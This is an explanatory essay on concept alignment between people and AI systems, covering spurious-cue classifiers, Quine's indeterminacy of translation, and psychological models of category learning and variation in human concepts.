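# Shared concepts and categories in cooperation between people and AI systems

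## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to share a concept?

People who work together rely on each other to mean roughly the same things by the same words. A request to deal with the urgent messages first works because both colleagues would pick out roughly the same messages. AI systems now take part in such work and use the same words, but they may not group things under those words as people do. Cognitive scientists, philosophers and computer scientists study this issue under the name "concept alignment", which means agreement between two parties on the concepts they use to describe and reason about the world.

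A person and an AI system can use the same word for different groups of things. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, to tell wolves from huskies. They gave it 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow, or a light patch at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Its labels were therefore right for pictures like the first 20, but wrong for wolves without snow and huskies in snow.

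The researchers had deliberately built a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They showed ten of its answers, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. Then the students saw the same pictures along with the parts of each image that the classifier had based its answer on. After that, three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

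A staged failure cannot show how often such failures happen on their own. Ribeiro and colleagues provide better evidence on this in a case that gets less attention. They trained a text classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on unseen posts from the same collection but 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, where guessing would score 50%. The posts contained headers and author names that revealed the category but were of no use for classifying web pages. After the researchers removed many such clues by hand, the score on the posts fell to 88.6%, while the score on the web pages rose to 69.0%. Choosing between the two classifiers by their scores on the posts would therefore have selected the one that did worse on the web pages.

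### The basic terms

A *representation* is the internal state by which a person or machine encodes something, such as a pattern of brain activity or a list of numbers in a network. A *category* is a set of things that someone treats as being of the same kind. A *concept* is the knowledge that a person or system uses to decide what belongs to a category and what follows from belonging. Somebody who has the concept of a wolf can tell wolves from dogs, expects a wolf to hunt and keep away from people, and knows that it is still a wolf in summer. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists several forms this knowledge can take, including definitions, sets of attributes, prototypes and stored examples. *Generalisation* is extending what one has learned from some cases to new ones, which is where the wolf classifier goes wrong.

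A *similarity space* arranges items so that those a person or system treats as more alike are closer together. Psychologists often build one from people's judgements of how similar things are. Most people would place a wolf in a snowfield close to a wolf in a meadow. Judging by its labels, the classifier places the wolf in the snowfield next to the husky in the snowfield.

On a workable definition, a person and an AI system share a concept to the extent that they sort things the same way and draw the same conclusions from the sorting, including in cases new to both. This makes sharing a matter of degree and easy to confuse with four other kinds of agreement.

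### Words, answers, representations and values

Using the same word is the weakest of these. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of two physicists, one a follower of Aristotle and the other of Newton, who both speak of "motion". Aristotle's physics sets out to explain changes of quality, while Newton's sets out to explain the mechanics of projectiles, and the shared word hides the fact that the two physicists mean different things by it. *Alignment Games* (2026), which proposes ways for people and AI systems to repair such differences as they work, also warns that shared language may hide a mismatch.

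Giving the same answers is better evidence of a shared concept, but only for the questions asked. For example, the wolf classifier and a zoologist would agree on all of the first 20 photographs.

Two systems can give the same output for every possible input and still differ internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that each draw the same picture of a skull. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so the finished picture records its output for every input it could receive. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search experiment. The researchers trained the other by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors. The two networks were organised in radically different ways. In the trained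 network, information that belonged together was split into disconnected pieces, and pieces that should have been independent interfered with one another. When the researchers varied the connections, the Picbreeder networks were far better at changing one underlying feature of a picture while keeping the rest in order. A follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), describes such tidy organisation as a demanding constraint that few solutions to a problem meet. It is only a hypothesis that large models have the same disorder, since this comparison used networks that draw one image each.

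*Representational alignment* is the degree to which two systems' representations agree, which researchers usually measure by comparing similarity spaces. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) review research on it across three disciplines and report that a closer match does not always bring better performance or more similar behaviour.

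Sharing concepts is also different from *value alignment*, which is agreement between an AI system's goals and conduct and what people want or hold right. A farmer and a conservationist may agree about which animals on a hillside are wolves and how wolves behave, but disagree about whether to shoot them. Values are also hard to align a system with. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that people's values are hidden and depend on context. Values also differ between people and cultures and change over time. Shared concepts would not remove any of these difficulties.

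### Why cooperation calls for some agreement on concepts

Cooperative AI is research that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a separate field and named four capabilities it requires. Larson describes them in the lecture slides *Cooperative AI*. Understanding is the ability to take account of the consequences of actions, what others will do, and what they believe and prefer. Communication is the ability to share relevant information openly and credibly. Commitment is the ability to make credible promises. Institutions are the shared rules and beliefs that support the other three.

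Commitment matters most where interests conflict and somebody could gain by breaking a promise. Concepts matter for understanding and communication, which can fail even between partners who want exactly the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has to judge whether a pedestrian, walking fast and looking at a phone, is aware of it. To predict what the pedestrian will do, the car's software has to distinguish attentive pedestrians from distracted ones, or make another distinction that serves the same purpose. A system that sorted pedestrians only by height and speed would lack the distinction it needs to make that prediction.

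Communication depends on shared concepts more directly. Speakers need *common ground*, the things that partners in a conversation know, believe or assume they share. Without any, Dafoe and colleagues write, "all signals will be meaningless". Their example of a useful signal is a request to carry a box into the lounge, which replaces a long series of instructions about single movements. The request works only if both partners would pick out the same object and the same room.

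The Stag Hunt, a standard problem in game theory, shows why shared concepts matter. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, both gain 1 if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes after stag alone loses 1.2, and a hunter who goes after hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Each does well to hunt stag only if the other does, so knowing the payoffs is not enough to decide. If one hunter says "stag" and the other understands, both do best to hunt stag. This assumes that both use "stag" for the same animals. Suppose instead that the second hunter uses "stag" for animals the first would call hares. Both are honest, want the same outcome and do what they said they would, yet the first hunter ends up hunting stag alone and loses 1.2.

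Partners need to agree only on the distinctions that their joint task depends on. Drivers, for example, coordinate very well by keeping to one side of the road, whatever else they think about roads. It is hard for partners to know when they agree on the distinctions they need.

### The "gavagai" argument

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave this difficulty its best-known form. As described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, his argument starts with a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, and a native speaker says "gavagai". She guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests this by pointing to other animals and asking "gavagai?" The speaker says yes to another rabbit and no to an owl. After many such trials, she is confident that her guess is right.

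A second translator guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part". He runs the same trials and gets the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached rabbit part. "Stage in the life of a rabbit" also passes the tests. More pointing will not show which translation is right, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts and to its present stage.

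The natural reply is to point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would seem to show that "gavagai" does not mean a rabbit part. Quine answered that the question depends on how we translate "is the same as". The native phrase might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as", and then a yes would fit the second translator's guess too. He concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the reply, while Christopher Hookway and others defended Quine. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) took up the dispute decades later. Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, not just translation, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees.

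Any finite set of uses of a word fits more than one meaning, so agreement up to now does not prove agreement in the next case. This point is weaker than Quine's, and Chomsky would accept it, but it is enough for cooperation between people and machines. The rival meanings Quine described never lead to different behavior in practice. A partner who meant "undetached rabbit part" by "rabbit" would point to the same spots in the grass as everyone else. But a system that meant "snow" by "wolf" would disagree with people on the first photograph of a wolf in summer. Quine's stronger version may still matter in practice for systems that go on learning, since the two skull networks gave identical answers until somebody altered their connections.

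Quine never denied that people translate foreign languages. The translator settles on "rabbit" because she assumes the speaker is a reasonable person much like her, who also believes in rabbits and trees. Can anyone assume the same about a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this question. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant example or statement as valid (1) or invalid (0), and the correct interpretation is *f*\*. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one or two questions will expose the mistake. An examiner can therefore find a small set of questions, a "keystone", that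 a person can answer entirely correctly only if *f* = *f*\*. The same exam is a sound test of a language model if the possible interpretations are the same for models as for people. If models can go wrong in other ways, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have an *f* that differs from *f*\*.

To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed in 40% of attempts to produce an example of it and 40% of attempts to edit one. They were also wrong in rather more than a quarter of cases when judging whether a given example fitted the concept, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing. These models date from 2024 and early 2025,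 so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The premise about people is also a little generous, since some students can probably define a game theory concept correctly and still misapply it. But whatever the rates, a right answer is evidence of a shared concept only given assumptions about how the answerer could be wrong.

### The claim that concepts come first

Rane and colleagues conclude from arguments of this kind that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values. This claim, the concept-alignment thesis, differs in focus from most discussion of AI alignment, which concerns values.

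In Rane and colleagues' most telling example, an adult pours the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one while a young child watches. The child still believes the tall glass holds more, because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. The adult and child may care equally about fairness and still be unable to agree on who got the fair share. Rane and colleagues also cite two AI systems, the wolf classifier and a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. The classifier can only illustrate the danger, because its makers built it to fail. Rane and colleagues say the car's software had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk.

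Rane and colleagues think a person and an AI system can share concepts without having identical minds. If one person thinks of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, they can still shop together. People differ more over "love" or "democracy", but they can talk through their differences. Rane and colleagues want talking with an AI system to work as well as talking with another person, and they judge success by what a reasonable person would expect of a partner. They doubt that current training achieves this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a system's outputs and developers use the rankings to adjust its behaviour. Rane and colleagues write that nobody knows whether this leads the system to form human-like concepts at all.

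The juice example supports part of the thesis, that a shared value may not be enough to produce agreement in practice. It does not show that the concept has to come first, because an adult can let the child choose a glass and get a division that both accept, without teaching the child about volume. Ilievski and colleagues think it is enough for a team that a model's output matches human concepts, whatever process produced it, whereas Rane and colleagues want a shared conceptual structure beneath the words. These positions are closer than they look. Matching output on familiar cases is too little, as the snow example showed, but a match on all cases would satisfy almost anyone who only wants to get a job done. Since nobody can check all cases, what goes on inside a system matters as a guide to the unchecked ones.

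Rane and colleagues argue from philosophy and examples, so their thesis is best treated as a hypothesis. If it is right, partners whose concepts match more closely should cooperate better, other things being equal, and a system trained only to behave as people prefer should go wrong where its categories differ from theirs.

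## How do people learn categories?

People learn most everyday categories from a few labelled examples. A parent points at a dog and says "dog", and the child soon uses the word for dogs that nobody has named for her. A few examples always fit many possible categories, as the "gavagai" argument showed, so the learner must add something. Psychologists disagree about what she adds, what she stores, and how she uses it to classify new things. Their accounts also differ on what two learners must have in common to sort new things the same way.

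### Definitions and prototypes

On the oldest account, a category is defined by a list of features, and something belongs to the category only if it has all of them and always belongs if it does. Learning the category means finding that list. In the 1950s Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin studied this with cards that varied in features such as the shape, colour and number of their figures. The experimenter had a rule in mind, such as "red squares". Participants chose cards, heard whether each one fitted, and dropped the rules that the answers contradicted. People can learn a definition when somebody has built a category around one, and two learners who find the same definition will agree on whether any new card belongs.

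Few everyday categories seem to work by definition. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 students to judge category membership for 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit", and to repeat the task in a second session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. But they disagreed with each other about in-between items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. If they had known a definition and applied it carelessly, they should have been inconsistent about chairs too.

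Eleanor Rosch proposed that some members of a category are better examples of it than others. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked people to list the attributes of category members that others had already rated for typicality. The more typical a member was, the more attributes it tended to share with the rest of its category. This suggests a second account, in which the learner stores a *prototype*, a summary of what members are usually like, and puts a new item in the category whose prototype it most resembles.

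In the classic experiment, published in 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made distorted copies of a few dot patterns by moving the dots, then taught people to sort the copies. Participants never saw the original patterns in training, but afterwards they sorted the originals about as well as the copies they had practised on, and better than new copies.

If people store prototypes, two learners can generalise alike without having seen the same examples, as long as their examples have the same average and they judge similarity in the same way. But an average loses information that people seem to keep. Spoons, for instance, tend to be either small and metal or large and wooden, so few spoons resemble the average of the two.

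### How generalisation falls with distance

Judging how closely an item resembles a prototype, or anything else, requires a measure of similarity. In 1987 the American psychologist Roger Shepard proposed one as a universal law. The chance that someone extends a property from one item to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in similarity space. In its simplest form, the chance is e^(−*d*), where *d* is the distance and e is about 2.718, so each added unit of distance cuts the chance by the same proportion. Researchers usually estimate the distances from similarity ratings of many pairs of items, using a procedure called multidimensional scaling.

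*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) restates Shepard's explanation for the curve. Suppose someone eats one berry and finds it good. She assumes that good berries fill some region of the space that includes this berry, but she does not know the region's position, size or shape. A very similar berry falls inside most of the possible regions, and a very different one falls only inside the largest. Averaging over all the possible regions gives a nearly exponential curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

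The law fits a wide range of cases. Shepard found the curve in people's responses to shapes, colours, speech sounds and Morse code signals, and in pigeons' responses to colours. In *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, Cheng reports it for bees finding their way by a landmark. It also appears when nobody teaches the categories. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez had people make up names for novel objects. The chance that two objects got the same name fell exponentially as the difference between them grew.

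Most of these tests used small sets of simple, artificial items. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) used 120 photographs each of animals, fruits and vegetables. The study used 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were, and 390,819 new answers to a question about generalisation, which asked how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could answer from knowledge of it. For similarity between fruits, the best-fitting exponential curve falls from about 1 at a distance of 0 to 0.50 at 0.25, 0.26 at 0.5 and 0.11 at 1.

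The evidence from the enzyme question is weaker. The exponential curve accounted for 85% of the variation in similarity between animals, but only 52% of the variation in the enzyme answers about animals and 20% in those about vegetables. Much of the shortfall is noise, since two random halves of the vegetable answers correlated at only 0.19. A quadratic curve bending the same way fit nearly as well as the exponential, so the general shape is better supported than the exact formula. All the participants lived in the United States.

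Shepard's law describes how far people generalise once items have positions in a psychological space, but it does not determine those positions. Two learners can both follow the law and still disagree if one places tomatoes near apples and the other places them near peppers.

### Stored examples

In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people remember individual examples of a category, or *exemplars*, and compare a new item with each one, without storing any summary. They tested this with items that had four features, each with two possible values, written here as 1 or 0. Members of one category mostly had 1s, so its prototype was 1111. The member 1110 matches this prototype on three features and the member 1010 on only two, so on the prototype account 1110 should be easier to learn. But 1010 differed by a single feature from two members of its own category and none of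 the other, while 1110 differed by a single feature from one member of its own category and two of the other. People learned 1010 more easily, as they should if they were comparing it with remembered examples.

Robert Nosofsky combined this idea with Shepard's law in the *generalized context model*. For features that people can attend to separately, such as size and colour, its usual form has three steps:

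*d*(*i*, *j*) = *c* × [*w*₁|*x*ᵢ₁ − *x*ⱼ₁| + *w*₂|*x*ᵢ₂ − *x*ⱼ₂| + …]

*s*(*i*, *j*) = e^(−*d*(*i*, *j*))

P(A | *i*) = (sum of *s*(*i*, *j*) over stored members *j* of A) ÷ (sum of *s*(*i*, *j*) over all stored examples *j*)

The first line gives the distance between a new item *i* and a stored example *j*. *x*ᵢ₁ is the new item's value on the first dimension, such as its size. The weights *w* add up to 1 and represent how much attention the learner pays to each dimension, while *c* represents how finely she tells items apart. The second line is Shepard's law. The third line gives the chance that she puts the new item in category A.

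The two accounts can put the same item in different categories. Suppose items differ only in size and *c* is 1. Category A has members of size 1 and 9, category B has members of size 6.5 and 7.5, and a new item has size 8.5. The prototypes are the averages, 5 for A and 7 for B.

| Account | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | e^(−3.5) = 0.030 | e^(−1.5) = 0.223 | 12% |
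| Stored examples | e^(−7.5) + e^(−0.5) = 0.607 | e^(−2) + e^(−1) = 0.503 | 55% |

A learner who stores prototypes will almost always say B, because A's average falls where A has no members. One who stores examples leans slightly towards A, because she remembers the member of size 9.

Nosofsky's strongest evidence for the exemplar model comes from using one task to predict another. *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* reports an experiment in which people learned to identify 16 items individually. Nosofsky used their mix-ups to work out the distances between the items, and from those distances the model accurately predicted how people would sort the same items in four different categorisation tasks. The predictions were accurate only if the model included shifts of attention between tasks, which gave more weight to the features that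 mattered for the categories. The model also works for categories with very irregular boundaries. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes a study by McKinley and Nosofsky in which five people learned two such categories of circles, which varied in diameter and in the angle of a line inside them. The exemplar model fitted their choices better than its rivals did.

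This account also fits Posner and Keele's result. Nosofsky and Johansen point out that the prototype resembles many stored examples at once, whereas a practised example may closely resemble only itself. The prototype can therefore have a higher total similarity even though nobody has stored it. But the account is hard to refute, because a researcher who can adjust both attention and sensitivity can fit a great many results, including some that look like the use of rules. It also doesn't explain why a learner should attend to one feature before getting any feedback.

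For two learners to generalise alike on this account, they need similar examples in memory, similar distances between them and similar attention.

### Clusters, and the order of learning

Other accounts lie between one prototype and a full set of examples. In John Anderson's 1991 rational model, the learner sorts items into clusters as they arrive. For each new item, she weighs how well it fits each existing cluster against the chance that it belongs to a new one, giving larger clusters a higher starting probability. In SUSTAIN, a model by Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis, the learner begins with few clusters and adds one when an item surprises her, for instance by having a label she didn't expect. In the example above, such a learner might keep A's two distant members in separate clusters and merge B's members into one cluster at 7. If each cluster counts once, the chance of A is 0.607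 ÷ (0.607 + 0.223), or 73%.

The best evidence for SUSTAIN comes from a set of problems that Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. Learners sort eight items, which vary in shape, size and shade, into two groups of four. This is easy when one feature determines the group, harder when people must combine two features, as in "black triangles and white squares", and hardest when they can do little except memorise each item. SUSTAIN typically solves these three problems with two, four and eight clusters, so the problems that people find harder also take more clusters. Its weakness is that the number of clusters depends on the order in which items arrive and on settings that the modeller chooses. Two learners with the same memories of the same items could form different clusters because they saw the items in a different order.

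People may also change their approach as they learn. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes work by J. David Smith and John Paul Minda that used categories with one exception each. Category A had the prototype 000000, five members that each differed from it by one feature, and an exception such as 111101, which looks much more like the other category's prototype, 111111. People put the exceptions in the wrong category at first and improved only late in training. The prototype account fit their early choices better, while the exemplar account fit their later choices better.

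A learner who stores only examples can show the same pattern just by getting better at telling the items apart, so the pattern alone doesn't show that people begin with a summary and move on to memorising. If every mismatched feature halves the similarity between two items, the exemplar model puts the exception in its proper category about 42% of the time. If every mismatch cuts similarity to a fifth, the figure is just over 70%.

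Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, make a similar point about learning verbs. Jian and Manning had found that GPT-2, an early language model, began to distinguish classes of verbs about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within a class. They took this as a sign that it learned abstractions first. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran the same tests on simulated learners that kept a separate record for each verb and could not form classes. One of these learners was unaffected by chance variation in the order of its data, and it also distinguished the classes first in 85% of 5,400 runs. Another could make either distinction first, depending on how strongly single observations counted. The order in which knowledge appears is therefore poor evidence of how a learner stores it, for people as well as models.

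### When the same labels teach different concepts

Suppose two learners each see a red circle called A and a blue square called B. One attends mostly to colour, the other mostly to shape. If both then see a red square, the first will probably call it A and the second B.

In Nosofsky's model, let each difference in colour or shape count as 1, and let *c* be 4. The first learner gives colour a weight of 0.9 and shape a weight of 0.1, and the second does the reverse. When shown the red circle again, each has a 98% chance of saying A, and each has the same chance of saying B for the blue square. But for the first learner, the red square is 0.4 from the red circle and 3.6 from the blue square, so she has a 96% chance of saying A. For the second, the distances are reversed, and the chance of saying A is 4%.

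Both learners had the same examples, labels and learning method, and both would pass any test on what they had been taught. They would also disagree about a blue circle. A single labelled red square would reveal the difference, but someone has to think of showing them one. The wolf classifier went wrong because it was never given an example like that.

### Inference from a few examples

People are surprisingly good at guessing which category a speaker means. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths treat this as *Bayesian inference*, in which a learner starts with a degree of belief in each possible meaning, its *prior*, and revises it according to how well that meaning predicts the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea to new words. Their central assumption is that a speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers. If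 a possible meaning *h* covers size(*h*) things, the probability of a particular set *X* of *n* examples is

p(*X* | *h*) = (1 ÷ size(*h*))ⁿ

as long as all the examples fall under *h*, and 0 otherwise. This is the *size principle*: smaller categories that fit the examples gain on larger ones, and gain more with every example.

A learner who hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep" might think the word means "dog" or "Dalmatian". Suppose there are ten times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and she starts out thinking "dog" is 20 times as likely, because people more often name things at that level. After one example, the odds are 2 to 1 for "dog", so she thinks it 67% likely that a Labrador is also a fep. After three Dalmatians, the odds are 50 to 1 for "Dalmatian", and the Labrador's chance falls to 2%. The examples haven't ruled out "dog", but three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence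 if the word covered all dogs.

Xu and Tenenbaum found this pattern in 22 students, who saw photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles with made-up names. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, the students picked 76% of the other items in the broader category, such as other dogs. After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they picked 16%. After three examples of different kinds, such as three different breeds of dog, they picked 91%. The drop from 76% to 16% is hard to explain if people merely learn which features go with a word, because every Dalmatian has all the features of a dog as well as all those of a Dalmatian.

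John Spencer and colleagues challenged the result in 2011. When they showed the examples one after another instead of together, three Dalmatians made people slightly more willing than one did to include other dogs. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each and reproduced both results. Showing the examples together or in sequence made no reliable difference, but the order of the trials did. If the trials with three examples came first, people gave narrow answers even to a single Dalmatian. Lewis and Frank think that these participants still had the earlier examples in mind. That is plausible where the same word named both sets, but the difference between one and three examples also vanished in experiments that used a new word each time, where the earlier examples should have been irrelevant. People seem to be working out what the experimenter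 wants as well as what the word means.

In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths found wider support for the size principle in a varied collection of data. People also consider where examples come from. *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, by Lewis and Frank, confirmed in five experiments that learners generalise more narrowly from an example chosen by a knowledgeable teacher than from one given by someone who did not know the word, though the effect was smaller than in the original study.

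The size principle alone cannot explain how people generalise. Xu and Tenenbaum note that a learner who gave every possible set of objects the same prior probability would always prefer the set containing only the examples, and so would never generalise. She needs to rule out nearly all sets before she sees the examples. In their model, the remaining categories came from participants' own similarity ratings, so the model explains how people choose among categories they can already imagine, but not how they come to imagine them. Two such learners will generalise alike if they consider the same categories, find them about equally plausible beforehand and make the same assumption about how the speaker chose the examples.

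### What children bring to the task

Children show some of these expectations early. In studies that Xu and Tenenbaum review, two-year-olds extended a new name to things of the same shape rather than the same texture, size or colour. A child with this *shape bias* would agree with the second learner and call the red square B. Three-year-olds took a new word to refer to a whole object, not to a striking part of it. When they learned a new word for a German shepherd, they were more likely to apply it to a poodle than to a bone, although dogs and bones go together in daily life.

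These biases help to explain why parents and children rarely run into the "gavagai" problem. A child who expects words to name whole objects will not consider "undetached rabbit part", and neither will her parents. They agree because they both dismiss the same rival meanings before seeing any evidence, though this does not refute Quine.

Biases that help children learn some words hinder them in learning others. A child who always mapped new words onto kinds at the level of "dog" could not learn "Dalmatian", "animal" or "wood", and researchers dispute whether children have that preference at all. Children must therefore be able to override their biases in response to evidence, some of which comes from how people speak. In an experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult pointed a child towards two trays and asked for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". Many children inferred from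 the mention of blue that "chromium" was also a colour, the olive green of the other tray, and about half remembered the pairing some five weeks later.

Some psychologists think children have these biases before they start learning words. Others think children learn at least the shape bias, paying more attention to shape as they hear names for more objects. If the second group is right, a learner who started with very different words might acquire a different bias and would then interpret the same new examples differently.

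### Theories and goals

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks in which knowledge of the world is of little use. In *Models of Categorization*, Wills reviews formal models of how adults sort abstract shapes, and deliberately limits the review to tasks of this kind. Gregory Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that such tasks leave out what holds a category together. Any two things are alike in countless ways (a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than a tonne), so similarity explains nothing until we specify which features matter. On their account, people decide this with *intuitive theories*, everyday beliefs about what causes what. In their example, a party guest jumps into a pool fully dressed, and we may conclude that he is drunk. Few people would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people, but being drunk would explain what he did.

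In a 1989 experiment, Lance Rips asked people about a round object about three inches across, between a US quarter and a pizza in size. They judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They knew that quarters are all made the same size, while a pizza can be made any size. A model that sorts by similarity alone cannot produce both judgments. But the theory account has no formula comparable to Nosofsky's, and it is often hard to predict which belief a person will apply.

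It is also unclear how children acquire such theories. Rane and colleagues describe Carey's proposal that children first learn some words as near-empty placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning, mainly by analogy. If that is right, a child and an adult can use a word together for years before they mean the same thing by it. To mean the same thing by a word, two learners of this kind need to share beliefs about causes, which they may not acquire from the same labelled pictures.

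People also make up categories on the spot to suit a goal. Lawrence Barsalou drew attention to these in 1983 with examples such as things to save from a burning house. Children, photographs and passports share almost no features, yet people can easily name more items of the kind. Barsalou found that people judged members of such categories by how well they served the goal, not by how close they were to the average, so the best food for a diet is one with no calories at all. "Urgent messages" is a category of this sort, and two colleagues with different goals for the day will sort the same inbox differently. Barsalou's account explains much less about categories that people learn with no particular purpose in mind, such as most of the kinds of birds they know.

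### What two learners must share

Definitions work for categories that people created by rule, such as odd numbers, but they fail as a general account. It is doubtful that people store prototypes, but Evans and Green (2006), in *Categorisation*, rightly insist that the typicality effects Rosch discovered are real and that every theory has to explain them. For learning simple items from feedback, the best-supported accounts are that people store examples or that they store clusters. These two accounts differ partly in degree, since a learner who gives each example its own cluster is storing examples.

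The Bayesian account is largely compatible with these accounts, because Xu and Tenenbaum set out to explain which conclusions people draw and why they make sense, and leave open what happens in the mind. Intuitive theories and goals are also compatible with them, and help to explain why a learner attends to some features and takes some categories seriously. The more exact accounts mostly take this as given.

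Learners may not need to store the same things to classify items the same way. In the example with sizes, the prototype learner and the exemplar learner disagreed because A's members lay so far apart. If the member of size 1 had size 10 instead, A's members would have sizes 9 and 10, and both learners would give the new item a 62% chance of being an A. When categories are compact, it can make little or no difference whether a learner remembers every member or only the average. Attention still matters, as shown by the two learners who disagreed about the red square despite having stored the same two examples.

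## How far do people share concepts, and how do they come to agree?

Most adults learned their words from different examples and may attend to different features, so their concepts probably differ. The size of these differences is a baseline for AI systems, since it would be odd to demand that a machine match people more closely than people match each other.

### How much concepts vary

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured how people's concepts of ten animals and ten American politicians differ. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, such as "finch". The participants answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", which covered every pair of the other nine animals. They answered every question twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

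People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. Agreement between different people averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 62% depending on the concept. If a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, two people picked at random match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. A simple rate of matching answers could not be as low as 33%, so the reported figure is probably some stricter measure. People must match rather more than half the time, so Marti and colleagues can't be quite right that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

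People might agree imperfectly because they all share one vague concept and answer somewhat at random, or because different groups hold different versions of the concept. To find out which, Marti and colleagues used a program that clusters people by their answers, without a preset number of clusters. It starts with everyone in one cluster, then removes people one at a time and reassigns each of them based on how well their answers fit each cluster and how large the cluster is, as in Anderson's model of category learning. It repeats this hundreds of times, until it settles on groupings that explain the answers without unnecessary clusters. The program also accounts for how often participants contradicted themselves, so carelessness alone should not create extra clusters.

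With about 90 people per concept, the program found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. A sample of that size will miss rare versions, so Marti and colleagues used a formula from ecology that estimates how many species live in a place from the ones caught there. It relies mainly on how many species were caught only once or twice. In a simplified form, if four clusters contain one person each and two contain two people each, about 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 more clusters remain unseen. The estimates for the whole population ranged from 5 to 50 clusters per concept, and Marti and colleagues concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. The chance that two random people belonged to the same cluster was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

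A second experiment gave similar numbers with a different method. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the program found 6 to 11 clusters per animal and 6 to 16 per politician. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. That disagreement may have been about the word "graceful" rather than about seals, as Marti and colleagues acknowledge.

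The estimated number of variants could be too high or too low. People answered each question twice in one session and may have remembered their first answers. If so, the 88% is too high, and the program counted some ordinary wavering as a difference of concept. But there were few questions, and the participants all lived in the United States, which would tend to hide variation.

People can agree on what a word refers to but differ in which things they consider similar. Two people who would point to the same birds at a zoo may disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, because one thinks of feathers and the other of swimming. They may then draw different conclusions about other animals from a new fact about penguins, but neither will be confused if the other says "look at the penguin".

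People disagree about what a word covers mostly in borderline cases. In 1973 the American linguist William Labov studied where people draw the line between cups and bowls of varying height and width. The line differed from person to person, and people disagreed more about unusual containers than about typical ones, just as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed more about bookends than about chairs.

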